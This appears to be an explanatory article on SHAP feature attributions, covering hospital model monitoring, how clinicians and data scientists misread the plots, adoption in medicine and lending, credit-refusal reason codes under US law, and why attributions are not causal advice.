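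Suppose a hospital has two equally busy operating rooms. A model uses only the room to predict how long an operation will take: 120 minutes in room 6 and 80 minutes in room 13. An operation in room 6 takes 125 minutes, so the squared error is 25. If the room were missing, the explainer would average the errors from the two rooms' predictions, 25 and 2,025, to get 1,025. The room therefore has a SHAP value of 25 − 1,025 = −1,000. If someone swaps the room labels, the model predicts 80 minutes for the same operation, the error rises to 2,025 and the SHAP value becomes +1,000.

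The team tried this on 147,000 hospital procedures with 2,185 features. They trained a model on the first year of data, then ran it on the next three years as if it were in use. Two-thirds of the way through the dataset, they deliberately swapped the labels of rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, presumably because the two rooms accounted for only a small part of it, but the plot for the room 6 feature shifted clearly at the swap.

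The plots also revealed two problems that nobody had planted. A temporary fault in the electronic records made the error from the general anaesthesia feature spike. The feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, gradually went from reducing the error to increasing it. The team traced this to new technology and staffing changes, which had changed how long one treatment for the condition took.

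This is some of the strongest evidence that shap can be useful in a hospital, because the team could check the explanations against known events. However, it was a simulation on old records, and monitoring all 2,185 features would mean watching a great many plots. The method also requires the true outcomes. A hospital learns the length of an operation the same day, but a model of twenty-year mortality could go wrong long before anyone could measure its error.

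### Why a risk factor in the model need not be a cause

A SHAP value describes how a model uses a feature, not whether changing that feature would help the patient. In the Prescience data, for example, the model's predicted risk rose when patients were breathing high concentrations of oxygen. Oxygen treats hypoxaemia, so the likely reason is that doctors give more of it to patients who are already in danger, and Lundberg and colleagues offered a similar explanation. A doctor who took the model's pattern as advice might turn the oxygen down.

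The model can also learn that a warning sign is harmless if doctors always intervene when they see it, because few of the patients who have it will then develop hypoxaemia. The team acknowledged that Prescience predicts what happens under usual care, and that patients with a low predicted risk may still need treatment.

The same problem weakens the team's claim that many hypoxaemic events could be prevented. They based it on their finding that about 20% of the predicted risk came from drugs and settings that anaesthesiologists control. That figure measures how much the model relies on those features, not how many events doctors would prevent by changing them.

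*Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* (2026) describes a SHAP analysis that identified low potassium or sodium as an important predictor of the gangrenous form of gallbladder disease, in which tissue dies. The abnormality was present in 87.7% of patients with that form and 48.1% of the others. The review warns against calling it a newly discovered risk factor, because severe illness, earlier treatment or the timing of the blood tests could produce the same pattern.

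A low SHAP value does not rule out a cause either. Anaesthesiologists who listed the main risks for hypoxaemia before surgery put lung disease second and asthma fourth. Both had little effect on Prescience's predictions, but the hospital records captured both conditions poorly.

### How data scientists and clinicians read the plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied whether data scientists could use such plots to find faults. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a model that predicted income, after planting problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average. Five participants used shap, and six used a generalised additive model, which is readable by design because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

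The participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six common problems that the exercise covered. Only four of the 11 noticed the odd spike at age 38. One shap user ran a statistical test, saw that it agreed with the SHAP plot about age and concluded "All's good!", although both reflected the same corrupted data. The same user reasoned that a public tool "must be doing something right". Another shap user complained that reading the size of each feature's effect from a force plot would take calipers.

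The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This group had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real charts, but rated it about as ready for use. People who saw SHAP charts also answered factual questions less accurately than people who saw charts of the additive model. The underlying models differed, so the charts alone may not explain the difference in accuracy.

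Few people in either group understood the charts, although all of them had access to a tutorial. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on charts of single predictions, and 1.9% could do so for charts of the whole model. About half did not understand the axes at all, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions.

Clinicians have similar difficulties. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff liked SHAP charts and found them quick to read. But several found the axes unclear until someone explained them, and one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Many approved of the explanations because the explanations matched their own experience. That is a risky test, since an explanation can seem familiar even when the prediction is wrong. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of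 Life* (2022) studied a tool for patients with ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement. It also concluded that clinicians needed a spoken explanation to understand SHAP values well enough.

The format of an explanation may matter more than the method used to produce it. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students said they understood and trusted a simpler method, Occlusion-1, more than SHAP. But once the researchers accounted for format, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 shown as text and SHAP shown as a chart, so the participants seem mainly to have preferred text.

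Two studies of other kinds of explanation suggest that clinicians' opinions are a poor guide to whether explanations help them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) found that doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. The explanations they rated as useful were not the ones they looked at most. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports an experiment in which clinicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction, a condition that Prescience's test did not include.

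### SHAP in medical research

SHAP has become common in medical papers, although its popularity varies widely by field. Three reviews published in 2026 counted how many studies used a method to explain their models:

| Subject of the review | Studies | Studies that explained their models | Studies that used SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy lifestyles | 65 | 22 | 21 |
| Palliative care | 121 | 61 | 9 |
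| Chronic kidney disease | 169 | 16 | 7 |

In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, SHAP accounted for almost every explanation, mostly in beeswarm plots and bar charts. Its use rose sharply in 2025. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, simple rankings of feature importance were five times as common as SHAP. Most of the kidney studies in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* did not explain their models.

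Researchers often don't use SHAP to explain predictions for individual patients, which is what attracted the anaesthesiologists in Seattle. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) reviewed models for sepsis in intensive care and found 64 studies with some form of explanation, most often SHAP. Most offered only a ranking of features for the whole model, and few connected the explanations to treatment decisions. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) acknowledged that it had not studied how clinicians understand or use its SHAP results.

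In anaesthesiology, SHAP is "the dominant XAI method" (XAI is short for explainable AI), according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026). The paper reports that "no prospective trial has directly compared AI-with-XAI against AI-alone" on outcomes around the time of surgery. It does cite several randomised trials in which algorithm-guided care improved patients' outcomes. Those trials support the use of predictions, but they do not show whether adding an explanation helps patients.

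## Use in lending and other business

Many companies adopted SHAP because, like the anaesthesiologists in Seattle, they wanted both accurate predictions and reasons for them. "With SHAP values, we are finally able to get both!" wrote staff at the data-science firm Civis in an article on Data Science Central. Their example was a customer churn model, which predicts who will stop buying. Lenders had another motive, because US law requires them to tell applicants why they were rejected.

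### How many companies use it

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). Feature attribution was the most common technique among organisations that already used explanations, and Shapley values were its most common form. The main users were engineers checking their own models. One company that worked with lenders showed Shapley values to risk analysts before a credit model went live and to loan officers afterwards, but not to applicants. Many of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a group that studies good practice, so the interviews can't show how common these uses were elsewhere.

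The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives firmer numbers, from a survey the bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, another regulator. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75% used AI. Of those, 81% had some method of explaining their models and 64% used SHAP. Only general rankings of feature importance were more common, at 72%. Gradient-boosted trees and similar models, which Tree SHAP can explain quickly, made up 32% of all uses of AI, by far the largest share.

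The survey measured use by firm, so a bank that ran SHAP on one of its fifty models counted the same as a bank that ran it on all fifty. Firms could also have explanations and still not fully understand their systems. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a partial understanding of it, largely because they had bought models from other companies.

The shap repository had 25,700 stars on GitHub in August 2026. A star is a bookmark, and one from 2019 still counts even if the person has never run the code. Download counts may include a new download each time an automated system tests a program, and they miss people who use the versions of Tree SHAP built into XGBoost and LightGBM. Neither count shows whether anyone acted on an explanation or whether the explanation was right.

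The large cloud companies also sell Shapley-based explanations as part of their machine-learning services, and they use different algorithms:

- **Amazon SageMaker Clarify** uses Kernel SHAP.
- **Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning** trains a simpler stand-in for a model of tabular data and runs Tree SHAP on the stand-in.
- **Google's Vertex AI** averages over randomly chosen orders of the features, a method it calls sampled Shapley. For neural networks it also offers integrated gradients, a relative of the expected gradients in shap.

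The accuracy of Azure's explanations therefore depends on how closely the stand-in matches the real model. An explanation can add up exactly for the stand-in and still describe the real model badly.

### From SHAP values to reasons for refusal

Suppose a lender uses a linear risk score. It adds 0.02 for each percentage point of credit utilisation (the share of a borrower's credit limit in use) and 0.6 for each missed payment, and subtracts 0.01 for each month of credit history. An applicant with 80% utilisation, one missed payment and 24 months of history scores 1.96. The lender considers this too risky and refuses the loan.

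The lender can find the reasons by calculating SHAP values. In a linear model, the SHAP value for each feature is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average in the background data. The lender still has to choose which group's average to use, and the table shows three options, with each group's average in brackets.

| Applicant's features | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants who barely passed | Compared with all approved applicants |
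|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation of 80% | 0.40 (60%) | **0.70** (45%) | **1.00** (30%) |
| One missed payment | **0.54** (0.1) | 0.60 (0) | 0.60 (0) |
| 24 months of history | 0.36 (60) | 0.26 (50) | 0.48 (72) |
| **Total** | **1.30** | **1.56** | **2.08** |

The missed payment is the main reason when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but utilisation is the main reason when the comparison is with either group of successful applicants. The model, the applicant and the formula are the same in every column, and each column adds up correctly. The lender then translates the largest contributions into reason codes, such as "missed payments" or "balances too high compared with credit limits". This model has only three features, so all three reasons fit on the notice and the choice of background data changes only their order. If a model has hundreds of features and the notice has room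 for four reasons, that choice can determine which reasons the applicant sees.

Every column is correct, but each answers a different question. *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows that a Shapley explanation that compares a person with a group can be broken down into comparisons with each member of that group. A lender that wants to explain why one person failed where others succeeded should therefore compare that person with people who succeeded. According to *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook chapter, most practitioners never specify the reference data, the comparison group on which their attributions depend.

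### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to give specific reasons for refusing credit. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary says that lenders must disclose the "principal reasons" but does not set a number. Notices usually give up to four because the rules discourage more. The lender must name features that it actually considered, but as *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* points out, it need not say how or why a feature counted against the applicant.

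The law does not prescribe SHAP or any other method. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study for the research organisation FinRegLab, note that the guidance allows lenders to compare a rejected applicant with the average for all applicants or with people who scored at or just above the passing mark. It also allows other methods with substantially similar results. The first two columns of the table correspond to the two applicant comparisons and give different main reasons. A lender could therefore follow the guidance and send the same person either explanation.

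In a 2022 circular, the CFPB directly addressed complex models and reminded lenders to "validate the accuracy" of any method that only approximates the model it explains. A second circular, in 2023, dealt with lenders' use of the sample forms for these notices. According to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and they were still on its list of withdrawn documents in June 2026.

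Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty comes from the act and the regulation. But they no longer have an official statement of how it applies to models they can't interpret directly. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once and, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), did not question the content of any of them.

### Tests on credit models

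Blattner and Spiess tested whether explanation tools can identify the features that led to a credit refusal. They used records from a US credit bureau for 2009 to 2017 and trained several models, from a logistic regression to an XGBoost model and a neural network with hundreds of features. They picked 3,000 credit-card applicants for whom the XGBoost model predicted a risk of default above 10%, and treated them as rejected. They used each tool to identify four features that drove each refusal.

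Five technology companies took part in this task, four basing their answers on the shap package and one on LIME. The researchers added their own versions of both methods. Some tools ranked features by their raw SHAP values, so only features that raised the predicted risk could rank highest. Others ranked features by the absolute size of those values.

One test looked for other applicants who closely resembled the rejected person on the four named features. If those features really explain the refusal, the model should reject the lookalikes too. Another test changed the four features in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. These are the average results for the two complex models:

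| Method of choosing four features | Lookalikes the model would approve | Change in predicted risk (percentage points) | Applicants who would now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw SHAP values | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 | 2% |

Raw SHAP values clearly did best, while LIME was little better than chance. Tools that ranked SHAP values by absolute size did worse than those that used raw values. If an applicant's long credit history lowers the risk by more than any other feature raises it, ranking by size puts the long history first among the reasons for refusal. A mistake in one line of code can therefore make the notice false even when the SHAP values are correct.

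The advantage was smaller on the logistic regression. Lookalikes passed 9% of the time with raw SHAP values and 18% with LIME, but changing LIME's four features lowered the predicted risk by 12 points, compared with 7 for SHAP's. A linear model suits LIME because LIME's own approximation is linear.

The tools also disagreed with each other. Two tools that both ranked features by raw SHAP values shared an average of only 1.8 of their four features for the same applicant on the complex models, and 2.4 on the logistic regression. Part of the disagreement is harmless, because a large model may use many versions of the same information, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. When the researchers sorted features into 14 broader categories, agreement on the complex models rose to 2.25 out of four, so almost half of the reasons still differed. The companies had made their own choices in applying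 SHAP, and one considered only features whose effect always ran in the same direction.

These tests support using SHAP to find candidate reasons, but they can't show that those reasons were the true ones. Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and Spiess could only compare the tools with one another and with random or closely correlated features. They also couldn't test the translation into reason codes, because the credit bureau had hidden some of the feature names.

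Lenders also use such tools to look for discrimination. Some companies recommended dropping the few features that contributed most to differences between groups, but this did not significantly improve fairness and made the models noticeably less accurate. Automated searches for fairer models, which took fairness into account during training, worked better.

### Regulators and auditors

Financial regulators outside the United States have treated SHAP as useful but insufficient. In *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper that gives its authors' own views, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues list SHAP among the main ways to explain a complex model after training. They warn that such explanations may misrepresent the model, change drastically after a small change in the data, or fail to hold for a wider population. There is also no agreed way to check whether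 an explanation is correct, and a misleading one can look plausible.

The paper's proposals follow from these limitations. Banks may need several methods of explanation for a complex model instead of one. Regulators could allow a model that falls somewhat short of their standards for explanation if it performs much better than simpler models and the bank adds safeguards such as human oversight and automatic shutdown in extreme conditions. The paper suggests tighter limits for models that set a bank's minimum capital.

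The paper also cites an example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors of how an insurer might use SHAP to explain a premium, in which driving history had a 40% impact, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. These percentages are easy to read, but they don't show the customer which comparison produced them. In the loan example, the missed payment accounts for 42% of the total when the applicant is compared with all applicants and 29% when compared with approved ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that it may be better to tell ordinary customers what change would have altered the decision, such as a debt 15% lower.

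A company may also want to mislead an auditor. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can build a model whose SHAP explanation hides what the model really does. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* gives this as one reason for caution and says that simple scorecards, which regulators can check line by line, are still the default in consumer lending.

### Why an explanation is not advice

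An applicant who learns that high credit utilisation led to a refusal will probably try to reduce their utilisation. Blattner and Spiess found that changing a few features in isolation was usually not enough to reverse a decision by a complex model. In practice, changing one feature also usually affects others. For example, an applicant might pay off a credit card with a personal loan, which improves one feature and worsens another. Predicting the result requires knowing how the applicant's actions affect all the features, and a credit model doesn't contain that information.

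Lundberg gave businesses the same warning in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article written with Dillon, LaRiviere and two other colleagues at Microsoft. They simulated 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription, trained an XGBoost model on eight features and plotted the SHAP values. Because they had written the simulation, they could compare the plots with the true effect of each feature.

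| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Slightly positive | Sales staff offer more to customers who seem uninterested |
| Advertising | More spending, more renewals | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewals |
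| Economy | Stronger economy, more renewals | Positive | No difference, because it is independent of the other features |

The model was good for forecasting renewals, its original purpose, but the plots are a poor guide to what the company should change. Few managers would add bugs to a product to keep customers, so the error would be easy to catch. The advertising result is more dangerous because it looks sensible, and a company might discover the mistake only after spending the money.

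For advertising, Dillon and colleagues recommend a method called double machine learning. One model predicts advertising from the features that might influence both advertising and renewals, and another predicts renewals from the same features. The analyst subtracts each model's predictions from the actual figures and checks whether the remainder for advertising predicts the remainder for renewals.

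Suppose heavy users see $20 of advertising on average and renew 80% of the time, while light users see $10 and renew 60%, so advertising and renewals rise together. If heavy users who happened to see $25 of advertising also renew 80% of the time, the extra $5 had no effect. In the simulation, the method correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewals.

The method failed for discounts because the true cause of the pattern, how much each customer needed the product, was not in the data. It could not adjust for that need, so it estimated that discounts had a large negative effect. When an important cause is missing from the data, a company usually needs an experiment, such as giving discounts to customers at random. Sometimes partial randomness is enough, as when a company emails a random group of customers to encourage them to try a new feature.

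Adjusting for too many variables can also mislead. In the simulation, sales calls increased renewals partly by leading to more contact with the customer. The XGBoost model attributed part of this effect to contact, so the SHAP values understated the effect of calls. Double machine learning would also miss part of the effect if the analyst adjusted for contact. The analyst has to know which features cause the calls and which result from them, because neither method can determine this from the data alone.

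*Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) applied both kinds of tool to real sales data. Double machine learning gave an effect with the correct sign once the analysis included several possible confounders. "Correct" presumably means the direction that retailers would expect, since real data has no simulation to check against.
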